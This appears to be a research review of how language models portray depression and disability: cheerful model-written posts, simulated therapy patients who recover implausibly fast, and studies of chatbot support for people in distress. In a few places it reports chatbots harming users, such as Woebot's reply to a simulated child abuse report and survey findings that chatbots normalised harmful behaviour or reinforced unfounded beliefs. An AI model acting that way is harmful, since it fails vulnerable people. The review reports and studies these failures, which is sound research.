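The forum about depression might also seem to explain why so many Reddit posts showed signs of it, and the published figures set a limit on that explanation. The program found signs of depression in 46.7% of 1,249 posts, or about 583. Suppose that all 204 posts from r/depression were among them. That leaves 379 of the 1,045 posts from the other five forums:

$$\frac{583 - 204}{1249 - 204} = \frac{379}{1045} \approx 36\%.$$

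The true share must be at least this high, because every r/depression post that the program did not flag adds one to the other forums' total. The comparable figure for the models is zero out of 900. So including r/depression cannot explain most of the difference, however accurate the program is.

The result for tone is less robust. About 663 of the Reddit posts were negative. If these included all 204 posts from r/depression, only 44% of the posts on the other forums would be negative and 56% would be positive. The claim that disabled people's posts are mostly negative could therefore depend on one forum, although 56% positive would still be far below the models' figures.

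People with depression also write about other things. Sharma and Sirts used the alternative to VADER to classify posts from many parts of Reddit by 1,316 users who had reported a diagnosis of depression and 1,316 who had not. The users with depression had a higher share of negative posts, by six percentage points, but also a higher share of positive posts, by four.

| Topic | Users with depression | Other users |
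|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 14.4% positive, 46.4% negative | 13.4% positive, 31.3% negative |
| Animals | 28.0% positive, 26.0% negative | 19.1% positive, 23.9% negative |

The users with depression were the more cheerful group when they posted about animals. Their posts about relationships alone would give a much bleaker impression, and a support forum is likely to give a similarly distorted picture of their lives.

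The table also shows that Reddit users without a reported diagnosis were negative more often than positive on both topics. Bombieri and colleagues did not collect posts by non-disabled people, because they rarely mention that they are not disabled and are hard to identify. The study therefore cannot separate the gap between models and disabled people from the gap between models and Reddit users in general, which may be large.

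### The disability paradox

Surveys and interviews avoid some of these problems because the researchers approach the participants. In *The Disability Paradox* (1999), the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger describe interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because other people, including many doctors, assume such lives are miserable.

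If they are right, a cheerful portrayal can be accurate. Many of the people who post on r/disability about a refused claim might also tell an interviewer that their life is good on the whole, both sincerely. A collection of their posts would misrepresent their lives even though it recorded their bad days accurately.

Critics of the paradox point out that the sample was small and that nearly half of the participants with serious disabilities did not describe their quality of life as good. People may also change what they mean by "good", so someone who has spent ten years in pain might give a high rating to a week she would once have considered dreadful. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues tested whether patients overstate their happiness when they look back. They asked kidney patients on dialysis and healthy people to record their mood several times a day for a week. The two groups' moods were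 very similar, which suggests that the patients were not overstating their happiness. Some disabled scholars object to the word "paradox" because a disabled person's happiness is surprising only to people who expect disabled people to be miserable.

A stronger challenge comes from *panel studies*, in which researchers question the same people year after year and can compare their lives before and after they become disabled. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Richard Lucas used two of these studies to follow 679 people in Germany for an average of about seven years on either side of the onset of a disability, and 272 people in Britain for a shorter time. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, depending on the country and the severity of the disability, and recovered little afterwards. A fall of one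 standard deviation would take an average person to about the 16th percentile.

The economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee (2008) were more optimistic about the British data. They estimated that people with moderate disabilities eventually recovered about half of the satisfaction they had lost, and people with severe disabilities about 30%. Even this partial recovery fits badly with a story in which acceptance restores everything or leaves the person better off than before.

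Lucas's results and the paradox can both be true. Someone whose life satisfaction drops from eight out of ten to seven and stays there may still call her life good. Panel studies of onset also leave out people born disabled, who have no life before disability to compare. This matters here because autism, cerebral palsy, and many cases of blindness and deafness begin before birth, at birth, or in early childhood.

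Depression needs its own benchmark. Martin Binder and Alex Coad (2013), who also used British panel data, found that alcohol and drug abuse lowered wellbeing the most, followed by anxiety, depression and other mental illnesses, all of which lowered it more than stroke or cancer did. High satisfaction among wheelchair users therefore gives no reason to expect it among people with depression, and an average over all six of the study's personas would hide the difference.

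Robyn Cree and colleagues (2020) analysed a more recent source that measured distress directly, a large US survey from 2018. In it, 32.9% of disabled adults reported poor mental health on at least 14 of the previous 30 days, compared with 7.2% of other adults. The figure for disabled adults is high partly because the survey counted serious difficulty concentrating or remembering as a disability, even when a mental condition caused it. Still, the survey did not find its respondents among people seeking help on a forum. Its figure is roughly in line with the 36% calculated for the five Reddit forums, although the two measures are too different for the match to mean much.

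None of these sources describes a population in which almost everyone is content, but two-thirds of disabled adults in the US survey did not report frequent distress. A representative set of honest posts would therefore probably be much more positive than r/depression and much more negative than the models' output. Nobody can calculate exactly how positive from wellbeing surveys, because an unhappy person can write a cheerful introduction, and probably does so more often than a happy person writes a miserable one.

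### A study that would settle the size of the gap

All three models date from 2024 or earlier. Bombieri and colleagues submitted their paper in June 2025 and published it in April 2026, and they warn that the results apply only to the versions they tested. There is no strong reason to assume newer models write less cheerfully, since the paper cites earlier research in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote more positively about disability than their predecessors had. Repeating the test on 2026 models would take little work because the prompts, code and posts are public. Anyone could also use the existing data to score each forum separately, or to compare the models only with Reddit users who were introducing themselves.

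Disabled people did not judge any of the posts, as the researchers acknowledge, so it is unclear whether disabled readers would find the model-written posts false, merely bland, or similar to what they might post themselves. The preliminary paper also notes that some of the Reddit writers may have been bots or people pretending to be disabled.

A better study would give people and models the same task. Researchers would recruit disabled and non-disabled people through a representative survey, and ask them to write a social media post introducing themselves and describing their day. Current models would receive the same instructions and write as members of each group. If *p* is the share of posts that follow the uplifting arc, the quantity of interest is

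$$(p_{\text{model, disabled}} - p_{\text{human, disabled}}) - (p_{\text{model, non-disabled}} - p_{\text{human, non-disabled}}).$$

The first bracket measures how much models exaggerate the arc when they write as disabled people, and the second subtracts how much they exaggerate it when they write as non-disabled people. A result near zero would mean that models add no more uplift when writing about disability than when writing about life in general. Bombieri and colleagues have no posts by non-disabled people, and their disabled writers were doing a different task, so their data cannot supply either human term. About 400 writers in each human group would be enough to estimate each share to within roughly five percentage points. A separate estimate for depression would need another 400 people with depression.

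Disabled readers would then record, without knowing who wrote each post, whether it mentioned hardship, whether the hardship was resolved, and whether a change of attitude resolved it. Smith and colleagues' work on short stories suggests that these readers would often disagree, so each post would need several readers. The researchers should publish the disagreements alongside the averages.

The same researchers could ask the models for the kind of post found on the forums, such as a request for advice about a refused benefits claim or a treatment that has stopped working. If the models still wrote about gratitude and growth, the self-introduction format could not be the cause.

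It would also help to ask each human participant for a second, private account of the same day. Their public posts might be nearly as cheerful as the models' posts, and their private accounts much less so. Defenders of the models could then say that the models accurately imitate what people post. Critics could answer that disabled people were already hiding their distress in public, and that the models had learned to leave it out.

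## What happens when models play depressed patients

A model that writes a single post as a depressed person writes the ending before anyone can respond. When a model plays a therapy patient, the conversation lasts many turns, so researchers can see when the character starts to improve and what the therapist said just before. The comparison with people is also fairer than a comparison with Reddit posts, because the people and the models are doing roughly the same task.

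### What simulated patients are for

Trainee therapists develop most of their skills while treating real patients, who bear the risk of beginners' mistakes. *MyMentorLLM* (2026) attributes this to a lack of realistic practice, since expert supervisors are scarce and actors cannot reproduce the full range of mental illness on a large scale. Simulated patients could fill this gap. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes a course in which students practise with 30 of them. One is Katrina, a 24-year-old with depression who plays down her suicidal thoughts and gradually opens up if the student shows empathy. Researchers also use simulated patients to test AI therapists for dangerous behaviour, as in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026).

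Trainees learn partly from how a patient reacts. If Katrina cheered up as soon as a student suggested a walk, the student might suggest one to the next suicidal person too. An AI therapist tested on such a patient would appear effective whatever it said.

Some evidence suggests that trainees adapt to a simulated patient's habits. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, had 94 novice counsellors hold three text chats with simulated patients that resisted advice. A randomly chosen group practised without feedback, while the others could read AI feedback on their messages during the middle chat. In the group without feedback, the share of messages containing unhelpful suggestions fell by 5.9 percentage points, but the share showing strong empathy also fell, by 9.6 points. Louie and colleagues think the novices gave fewer suggestions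 because the patients rejected them, and showed less empathy because it did not change how the patients responded. The last patient was also less forthcoming than the others, which may have led the novices to ask more questions at the expense of empathy, so the patients' reactions may not explain the whole decline.

### From problem to change in a few messages

*PSI-Bench* (Hoang, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly simulated patients with depression improve. It started from 1,398 human conversations, each with a profile of the patient's circumstances, symptoms and resistance to support. Seven models played patients with these profiles, using two existing systems. *Patient-Ψ* gives the model a map of the patient's beliefs, thoughts, emotions and behaviour, based on cognitive behavioural therapy. *Roleplay-doh* turns experts' comments into rules for the patient and has the model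 check its replies against them. Another model played the therapist. Each conversation ran for up to 16 patient messages, or fewer if the human original was shorter.

A language model sorted the patients' messages into three stages that psychotherapy researchers use, and labelled small talk and other neutral replies as filler:

- In the *problem* stage, the patient is stuck and describes distress with little reflection.
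- In the *transition* stage, the patient begins to reflect or to consider alternatives.
- In the *change* stage, the patient shows a new understanding. The instructions to the classifier also listed acceptance, hope, a "growth mindset" and active planning.

A patient who moves through all three stages roughly follows the uplifting arc, but someone who only plans to ring the doctor would also count as reaching the change stage.

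In each of the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients' messages were still in the problem stage. Most simulated patients had left that stage by about the third turn, and their tone went from mostly negative to much more positive by about the fourth. The human patients' tone varied more. Between 30% and 50% of them were neutral at any given turn, and the share of positive messages rose a little before falling again. The simulated patients wrote almost no neutral messages after the first turn.

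The simulated patients also wrote much longer messages, averaging 64 to 319 words depending on the model and system, compared with 18 for humans. Counting turns therefore exaggerates how quickly the simulated patients changed. At 64 words a message, a simulated patient has written 256 words by the fourth turn, which would take the average human patient about 14 turns. A longer message also has more room for a reflective remark that moves it out of the problem stage. But length cannot easily explain the whole difference, because more than 40% of human messages were still in the problem stage after 14 turns.

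The model playing the therapist may have encouraged the quick recoveries. In one published conversation, the patient fears losing custody of their children. In its second message, the therapist asks the patient to picture a small step towards feeling more grounded, and the patient suggests taking a few minutes a day to breathe. The therapist then asks about moments of calm, and the patient remembers sitting outside with coffee before the family wakes up. A person might answer similarly if a therapist kept asking for something hopeful. Hoang and colleagues repeated the test with a second therapist model, trained on psychotherapists' preferences, and got consistent results, but they did not try a human therapist.

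### What the professionals could check

Twenty mental health professionals, mostly psychologists and social workers, checked parts of the benchmark. They labelled a sample of messages, and their majority label matched the classifier's 80% of the time for stage and 85% for tone. They agreed with one another only moderately, so even professionals find the boundaries between problem, transition and change fairly blurred.

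The professionals also read pairs of simulated conversations based on the same profile and chose the more realistic one. In about 92% of pairs, they chose the conversation from the system that the benchmark ranked higher. Hoang and colleagues made this task easier by choosing systems at least four places apart in a ranking of 14. They also showed the professionals the human conversation behind the profile, which probably drew attention to some of the features the benchmark measures, such as short messages.

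The professionals saw only the first three patient messages in each conversation, so their choices cannot confirm that patients become unrealistically positive by the fourth message. But they complained that some patients proposed coping strategies too early and described their distress as a "coherent story". One professional wrote that an especially detailed patient seemed to be "solving everything without any help".

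Larger models were not reliably more realistic. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best overall score when it used Patient-Ψ, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b outscored the larger gpt-oss-120b in both systems. But the overall score includes vocabulary and message length, and on the three stages alone, gpt-oss-120b was slightly closer to the human patients than gpt-oss-20b. The choice of system had a more consistent effect. Patient-Ψ scored higher than Roleplay-doh for six of the seven models and almost the same for the other.

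### Clients who agree too easily

Mental health professionals have made similar complaints about simulated clients. For *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025), 12 trained volunteers in Singapore chatted with SimClient, a distressed character played by GPT-4o. Six mental health professionals then watched recordings of the chats. They recognised SimClient's worries about school and friendships, but one called SimClient "too perfect" and another found it "too helpful" and implausibly easy to calm. They did not expect someone in real distress to become "positive and happy" within 11 minutes. In one chat, SimClient asked the volunteer how they were doing.

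One professional thought a volunteer might have mistaken SimClient's agreement for progress without considering that it could be trying to please. This problem is hard for trainees to notice. The volunteers rated SimClient as more realistic than the professional did in eight of the 12 chats, and less realistic in only two. The samples are small, and some volunteers also had doubts. One said that real people "just blurt things out" instead of speaking in paragraphs.

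In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore tested SimPatient, which plays people who misuse alcohol. Eighteen professional and student counsellors each held three ten-minute sessions with one patient. SimPatient generates an event between sessions, such as a relapse, but one student said relapses are much more common in reality. Others asked for more resistance and ambivalence, and one complained of the "perfection of the client". Even so, participants rated the realism of the patients' changes at 7.9 out of 10 on average, and students gave somewhat higher ratings than professionals.

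SimClient and SimPatient didn't play people diagnosed with depression, so their agreeableness is unlikely to come from how models understand depression. Other simulated patients are agreeable too. *Toward Accessible Psychotherapy Training Using AI-Driven Interactive Patient Avatars* (2026) lists overly cooperative patients among its limitations. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) describes existing simulated clients as unusually open and emotionally stable, whereas nearly all real clients resist to some degree.

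Developers have built simulated patients that resist more, but refusing every suggestion is not realistic either. Most of the novices in Louie and colleagues' study found the resistant patients authentic, though one thought they were stuck "in a loop". This participant said real people would call the third or fourth suggestion a good idea just to make the counsellor stop. If so, ready agreement can be a form of resistance, and a simulated client is unrealistic because it promptly feels better after agreeing.

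### Too many symptoms

Clinicians usually judge simulated patients by reading or interviewing them one at a time. In *TalkDep*, Wang, Perez and colleagues (2025) worked with three clinical psychologists to design 12 patients whose depression ranges from minimal to severe. Each has up to four key symptoms, because real patients rarely have every symptom. Two other psychologists interviewed the simulated patients and gave them an average rating of 3.92 out of 5 for qualities such as naturalness and realistic symptoms. Such ratings can show that each patient is believable, but not whether the group varies as much as real patients do.

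*The Average Patient* (2026) tests this variation with questionnaires. The best known is the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), so totals range from 0 to 27. The researchers told 17 models to answer as people with mild, moderate, moderately severe or severe depression, and compared their answers with those of 41,714 adults in a US health survey.

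They compared simulated patients with real people who had the same total, because the same total can describe very different illnesses. Suppose one person has five symptoms nearly every day and none of the other four:

$$3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0$$

Another has all nine, less often:

$$2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1$$

Both score 15. Their answers differ by 2 on the sixth item and by 1 on each of the other eight, which adds up to 10. The researchers measure variation by averaging this sum over pairs of people with the same total score.

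The simulated patients resembled the second person. For total scores from 15 to 24, the models answered "not at all" no more than 4.5% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for real people. In at least 99% of their responses, they reported all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. Across eight questionnaires, which also covered anxiety, trauma and eating disorders, real people's answers varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as the models' answers with the same totals.

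Even people pretending to be ill give more realistic answers than the models do. In an earlier study of trauma symptoms, researchers told 39 uninjured students to fake an injury to get their tuition fees reduced. These students answered "not at all" 90% as often as really injured students with the same total scores. When the 17 models played injured students, they gave that answer at most 37% as often. The human groups were small, but the difference is large.

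### The average-patient hypothesis

*The Average Patient* proposes that a model answers each question at the level typical of its assigned condition and severity. Every item on the PHQ-9 is a core symptom of depression, so a model told "mild" should choose 1 for all nine, and a model told "severe" should choose 3. The paper makes no prediction for moderately severe depression, which would fall between two answers.

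| Severity given to the model | PHQ-9 range | Predicted total | Models' median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 5–9 | 9 | 12 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 18 | 17 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | No prediction | 21 |
| Severe | 20–27 | 27 | 25 |

The hypothesis works well for moderate and severe depression. For mild depression, it predicts a total at the top of the correct range, but the models scored even higher. One possible reason is that they interpreted "mild depression" as a diagnosis, which usually requires a total of at least 10. To check this, the researchers described only a mild effect on daily life, without naming a severity. The two models they tested still scored above the mild range at least 94% of the time.

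The models also underreport symptoms for which the typical answer is "not at all". On a questionnaire about physical symptoms, they reported fainting 21% of the time, compared with 76% for real people with the same total scores. The models therefore exaggerate the usual symptoms and often leave out unusual ones, as a person might after learning about an illness from a list of its main features.

The researchers use information theory to explain why simulated patients differ so little. If *P* is the persona, *Q* is a completed questionnaire and *Q*ᵢ is the answer to question *i*, then

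$$H(Q) \le I(P; Q) + \sum_{i} H(Q_i \mid P).$$

The left-hand side measures how much the completed questionnaires vary. They can vary only because the personas differ in ways that affect the answers (the first term on the right) or because the model answers individual questions unpredictably (the second). A persona that specifies one of four severity levels supplies at most two bits of information, as much as the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The models' answers were also predictable, averaging 0.29 to 0.73 bits of randomness per question, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 for real people with the same total scores.

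Adding information to the persona makes the models' answers more varied, but less than it could. Models were given the intake forms of 400 counselling clients, which contain enough detail for every client to answer differently. Only 43% to 68% of the models' PHQ-9 answer patterns were distinct, compared with 97% to 98% for real people. In another test, one-line personas produced a median of 16% of the variation found among real people. Telling the models that people with the same severity differ raised this to 29%, and showing them five real people's answers raised it to 48%. None of the 52 combinations of model and settings exceeded 57%, even those with larger models or models that reasoned before answering.

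### Giving each patient a real set of symptoms

The simulated patients are also uniform in conversation. The researchers interviewed them using a fixed script with a question about each PHQ-9 symptom, and had other models score the transcripts. When the patients were given only a severity level, at least 97.5% appeared to have all eight symptoms other than suicidal thoughts. The TalkDep patients were more varied, but 81% to 100% of those with at least moderate depression also seemed to have all eight, compared with 45% to 80% of real people with the same PHQ-9 totals. The original psychologists could find each of these patients plausible because it isn't odd for one person to have all eight symptoms.

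The best remedy was to give each simulated patient the symptoms of a real person from the health survey and let the model describe them. This restored half to two thirds of the variation in those people's answers. Some of the variation was lost because of how the models described the symptoms. Five graduate students without clinical training read a sample of the interviews, and when a patient was supposed to have a symptom on "several days", they rated it as more frequent 75% of the time.

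Real profiles also make simulated patients more useful for testing. Patients given only a severity level had almost every symptom, so an AI interviewer that carefully identified each symptom would score the same as one that always reported all eight. Patients with real profiles lacked about 19% of the symptoms, and with them the careful interviewer matched 96% to 98% of the profile, while the other matched only 81%. A trainee who practised only on patients with nearly every symptom would have little chance to learn that some depressed people sleep well.

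One limit of the study is that most people in the US survey were not psychiatric patients, although the models were also more uniform than 2,359 older adults in a Chinese depression trial. The researchers also used TalkDep's personas without its dialogue system and did not run Patient-Ψ or Roleplay-doh, so the results don't show how varied simulated patients would be in those three systems.

### Too ill at first and well too soon

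Models make depressed patients recover too quickly and also give them too many symptoms, and Hoang and colleagues' results contain signs of both errors. Negative messages dominated the simulated patients' early turns but not the human patients'. A few turns later, the simulated patients were more positive than the human patients. Models tend to give everyone the same severe start and quick improvement, rather than simply making depression sound milder than it is.

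This supports the view that stereotyping is the underlying fault. Bombieri and Rospocher found a similar pattern when models filled in surveys as disabled people, and their answers described much less satisfying lives than their cheerful posts suggested. Critics of uplifting portrayals are still right about the conversations, where few patients remain stuck.

The evidence for the two errors comes mostly from different simulated patients, so it is unclear how the errors are connected. Researchers could investigate this by giving the same simulated patient the PHQ-9 before and after a therapy session. The questionnaire covers the previous two weeks, so half an hour of conversation should hardly affect a real person's answers. If the simulated patient's score fell sharply, the model would have changed the patient's reported symptoms to fit the hopeful conversation. If the score stayed the same,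 the hopeful remarks might be little more than politeness towards the therapist.

Recordings of real therapy would be a better standard for the pace of change than the human conversations in *PSI-Bench*, which were not recorded in clinical treatment. About two thirds were online chats in which one crowdworker sought help and another offered it, and many of the rest were acted. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Someone typing briefly to a stranger may never get beyond describing the problem, while an actor demonstrating a counselling technique may show quick improvement because the demonstration is supposed to show that the technique works.

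With patients' consent, researchers could give a model the transcript of a real session up to a certain point, ask it to write the patient's next message, and compare that message with what the patient actually said. A model therapist could not have caused any excess hope in the model's message, because the model would be responding to a human therapist. If the patients had also completed the PHQ-9, researchers could use the same data to test whether the model keeps each patient's symptoms consistent throughout a session.

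Recordings of the same patients over several weeks would be even more valuable. A depressed person may leave one session with a plan and return the next week having done none of it, and a single conversation cannot show how often that happens.

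## Whether misplaced positivity harms people who are struggling

A model can portray depression inaccurately without hurting anyone. Misplaced positivity does harm only if it affects someone, and it could do so in four ways:

- A chatbot answers a person in distress too cheerfully, and the person feels dismissed.
- A person who is struggling reads an uplifting portrayal and feels worse.
- Employers, clinicians or officials read uplifting portrayals, expect people to cope, and offer them less help.
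- A writing tool makes a person's own account sound brighter than it should, so whoever reads the account underestimates the trouble.

Most of the evidence concerns replies to people who are struggling. Psychologists tested whether cheerful remarks help unhappy people long before chatbots made them, and researchers have since surveyed and interviewed people who confide in chatbots.

### Comforting someone with low self-esteem

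*You Can't Always Give What You Want* (Marigold, Cavallo and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways of comforting a person. *Positive reframing* presents a bad event in a better light, as in "that's not so bad" or "at least you learned something" (examples from the New York Times' *When Negativity Is What We Need*). *Negative validation* tells the person that feeling bad makes sense, as in "that really sucks".

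The paper reports six studies, with about 1,000 participants aged 18 to 30, according to Truthdig's *Don't Try to Cheer Me Up, Man*. In three of them, people imagined receiving support, talked to someone who was secretly working for the researchers, or described support they had recently received. In all three, people with low self-esteem were less receptive to reframing than people with high self-esteem, but just as receptive to validation. A University of Waterloo summary reports no evidence that reframing helped people with low self-esteem.

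The other studies examined the people giving support. These supporters had some idea that reframing would work less well on a friend with low self-esteem, but still intended to offer it. In real conversations, they reframed as often for these friends as for others, and validated these friends' feelings less often. When the friend did not accept the comfort, the supporters felt worse about themselves and the friendship.

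These studies show that many people dislike this kind of comfort, but not that it harms them. They also selected participants by self-esteem. Low self-esteem is common in depression, but plenty of people have one without the other.

A possible explanation is that praise conflicts with what these people believe about themselves. In *Self-esteem, epistemic needs, and responses to social feedback*, Hoplock, Stinson and colleagues (2018) found that people with lower self-esteem felt they did not deserve positive feedback. Other experiments suggest that such people may enjoy praise at first but stop enjoying it once they compare it with their view of themselves. A user's rating immediately after a chatbot's compliment could therefore be too favourable.

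Praise can still help people with low self-esteem, at least when it comes from someone who knows them well. Marigold, Holmes and Ross (2007), in *More Than Words*, varied how abstractly participants described a recent compliment from a romantic partner. With the right instructions, people with low self-esteem felt as good about the compliment, themselves and the relationship as people with high self-esteem did.

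### Affirmations and a failed replication

A chatbot might also suggest that an unhappy user repeat an encouraging sentence. Wood, Perunovic and Lee (2009) tested this advice in *Positive Self-Statements*. In one experiment, 68 people wrote down their thoughts for four minutes, and half of them also told themselves "I'm a lovable person" whenever they heard a bell. Repeating the sentence left people with low self-esteem feeling worse than those who did not repeat it, but it made people with high self-esteem feel better.

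In a second experiment, people with low self-esteem felt worse when they focused on how the sentence was true than when they focused on how it was both true and untrue. This suggests that people accept encouragement more easily when it leaves room for doubt.

Dividing 68 people by self-esteem and by task left only about 17 in each group. In *On the failure to replicate past findings regarding positive affirmations and self-esteem*, Flynn and Bordieri (2020) tried to reproduce the harm and could not. The 2014 research on reframing does not depend on the original finding, but the two aren't fully independent because Joanne Wood worked on both.

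### Being told that a feeling makes no sense

Other experiments compare replies that accept a feeling with replies that question it. Neuroscience News' *The Power of Validation in Helping People Stay Positive* describes three by Jennifer Cheavens and colleagues at Ohio State University. Across the three, 307 students recalled something that had made them angry and described it to an experimenter, who either said the anger was understandable or questioned it. Recalling the event lowered the students' positive emotions, which then fell further in those whose anger was questioned but not in those who were told it was understandable. The two groups reported similar levels of negative emotion.

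Chad Shenk and Alan Fruzzetti (2011) gave people stressful mental arithmetic and commented on their feelings between rounds. People who heard invalidating comments reported more negative emotion than people who heard validating ones, and had faster heart rates and stronger skin responses to stress.

Both studies measured effects over minutes. The invalidating experimenters were also ruder than a chatbot that tells a burned-out student to drink water and take a walk. The experiments do not show whether a friendly reply would hurt less or be harder to object to.

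### Woebot and a child's message

The best-known case of misplaced positivity from a chatbot dates from 2018, before the current generation of language models. BBC journalists tested Woebot, an app that offered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, by posing as a 12-year-old who was being forced to have sex. Woebot's reply expressed sympathy, then said the message "shows me how much you care about connection" and called this "really kind of beautiful". It did not tell the user to contact the police or a helpline.

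Woebot's designers had written its replies in advance, and the software apparently classified a report of rape as a worry about relationships. A large language model would be much less likely to make that mistake. An app can reply terribly to a rare message and still help people on average. *A Conditional Companion* (Purohit and Heuer, 2026) cites a controlled trial in which Woebot reduced symptoms of depression over two weeks and participants described it as empathetic.

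Professionals have noticed milder failures in newer systems. In *Evaluating an LLM-Powered Chatbot for Cognitive Restructuring* (2025), mental health professionals reviewed a chatbot that helps users question their negative thoughts. All praised how it validated emotions, but several warned of toxic positivity. When one user gave hardly any evidence against a negative thought, the chatbot replied, "That's a great example!" One professional said that in another conversation, the chatbot's relentless cheer overshadowed the user's bad experiences and could feel "almost invalidating".

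### People and a small model answer the same posts

Almajed and ALdayel tried to measure how often such replies occur. They collected 745 Reddit posts, each with its highest-ranked human reply, and generated replies to the same posts with a small model, Llama 3.2 1B. They treated 366 posts from two advice forums as mild and 379 from r/stress and r/grief as severe. Two paid raters labelled each reply as dismissive, minimising, unrealistic or none of these. The raters also chose which of the two replies offered more emotional relief, without being told which was the model's.

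| Result | People, mild posts | Model, mild posts | People, severe posts | Model, severe posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | 11.9% | 3.5% | 7.0% | 15.4% |
| Minimising | 56.8% | 19.4% | 26.8% | 33.0% |
| Unrealistic | 20.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| None of these | 11.2% | 76.1% | 64.2% | 51.0% |
| Offered more relief | 1.6% | 65.8% | 50.1% | 33.8% |

These figures come from the paper's charts because its text assigns several of them to the wrong group. For example, in the text, the share of the model's replies to severe posts that were free of misplaced positivity is given as 20.0%. The four figures for that group then total only 68.9%, when they should total about 100% because every reply either has one of the faults or has none. In the charts, each group's figures do total about 100%, and they fit the statistical tests in the paper's appendix.

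Almajed and ALdayel conclude that models are more prone to misplaced positivity than people, particularly when the stakes are high. The correction changes this main finding, because in the corrected figures the model did somewhat worse than people on severe posts but far better on mild ones.

Nearly nine in ten human replies to mild posts counted as faulty, which seems implausibly high. This may be largely because the definition of minimising includes generic or oversimplified advice. For example, a stranger on r/advice who writes "just dump him" is oversimplifying, but hardly too positive.

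The labels are much less reliable for the severe posts, which matter more. The raters' agreement about misplaced positivity averaged 0.88 out of 1 for mild posts and 0.31 for severe ones. The people who wrote the posts did not judge the replies. The forum determined whether a post counted as severe, so a bereaved person's post on r/advice would count as mild. Llama 3.2 1B is also tiny compared with the chatbots most people use, with about one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

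One difference might persist in larger models. People answering severe posts often mentioned a similar experience of their own, and this made up about a third of the labels for how they framed their replies. The small model almost never did this. A better model could write "I lost my mother too", but the claim would be false.

Almajed and ALdayel also tested whether training could reduce the problem. They trained two other models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, on either 1,047 supportive replies that expressed strong emotion or the same number that expressed little or none. After training on the emotional replies, 62.1% of Mistral's answers to mild posts were minimising. After training on the unemotional ones, 58.4% of its answers to mild posts had no misplaced positivity. This might suggest that teaching a model to sound warm also teaches it to minimise people's problems.

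However, a program assigned these labels, and it was very inaccurate. In tests, it labelled 88.9% of the replies that were not minimising as minimising, and 91.7% of the replies that had misplaced positivity as free of it. The training result is therefore close to worthless as evidence.

### What chatbot users say

People who use chatbots for support mostly say it helps. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults in the United States who had used AI for emotional support and had a recent mental health problem. Just over half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year. Of all respondents, 74.8% said the conversations were often or very often helpful or relieving, and 3.0% said they were often or very often harmful or made things worse.

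Most participants who had received reframes from a chatbot wanted AI to offer them, which suggests that positive reframing isn't bad for everyone in distress. They were less happy with generic or repetitive answers, which 81.2% had received. Generic advice can minimise people's problems, so these answers are the survey's closest measure of misplaced positivity. People who received more of them also reported more bad outcomes, with a correlation of 0.37 after adjusting for distress and how much people used AI. It is unclear whether the answers caused those outcomes, because someone who feels terrible may find any answer generic.

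Participants also rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as more important than emotional warmth (4.46 versus 3.99 out of 5), though they rated both highly.

Varadarajan and colleagues asked whether a chatbot had ever encouraged or normalised harmful behaviour, discouraged the person from talking to others, or reinforced an unfounded belief. These were the more serious harms in the survey, and they had little to do with cheerfulness. At least one had happened to 44.1% of participants without active suicidal thoughts, 66.7% of those with them, and 19 of the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. Agreeing with a user's hopelessness is the opposite mistake from telling her to look on the bright side, and a developer who corrects one too strongly could cause the other.

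Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people in the UK with conditions such as depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress disorder, and their answers help explain why so many people value these conversations. One man compared his therapist to a "cold fish" and called ChatGPT friendly. It kept reminding him that he was caring for his mother and not wasting his life, which he described as "a good morale booster". This positive reframing worked for him, perhaps because it used a fact about his life. A woman in the same study said she never came away feeling more positive: "I just feel neutral." Many participants said that in a crisis they would want a person.

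In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (2025), 17 American adults with diagnosed depression tried a chatbot built on GPT-4o. They were mostly positive about it but still preferred human support. The researchers gave them scenarios such as setting goals or leaving the house, and deliberately avoided asking them to tell the chatbot about their own painful experiences, so the study was unlikely to provoke a badly misjudged reply.

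Critics worry that people will stop being honest about their distress, but these studies partly contradict that. One of Purohit and Heuer's participants told ChatGPT things he had withheld from his therapist. In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an autistic user of an AI companion said people judged them for oversharing, and that they felt safer sharing certain things with AI. But such people may be confiding only in software. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, the most common reason for turning to AI, given by 62.4%, was not wanting to burden or worry another person.

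All of these studies recruited people who had used chatbots, and most recruited people who had used them for support. Someone who received one dismissive answer years ago and never tried again would be missing from most of the samples.

### Reading uplifting stories when life is not improving

Uplifting portrayals could add to a general expectation that people should not feel bad. In *Perceiving social pressure not to feel negative predicts depressive symptoms in daily life* (2017), Egon Dejonckheere and colleagues asked 112 people with elevated depression scores to record their symptoms for 30 days, along with how much social pressure they felt not to be depressed or anxious. Pressure predicted a later increase in symptoms, but the reverse did not hold.

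The order of events makes it less likely that depression simply causes people to notice pressure, but something else could cause both, such as a quarrel with an impatient partner. In 2022, Dejonckheere and colleagues published a survey of 7,443 people in 40 countries. Those who felt more pressure from society to be happy reported worse wellbeing, and the link was stronger in happier countries. Neither study identified stories or posts as the source of the pressure.

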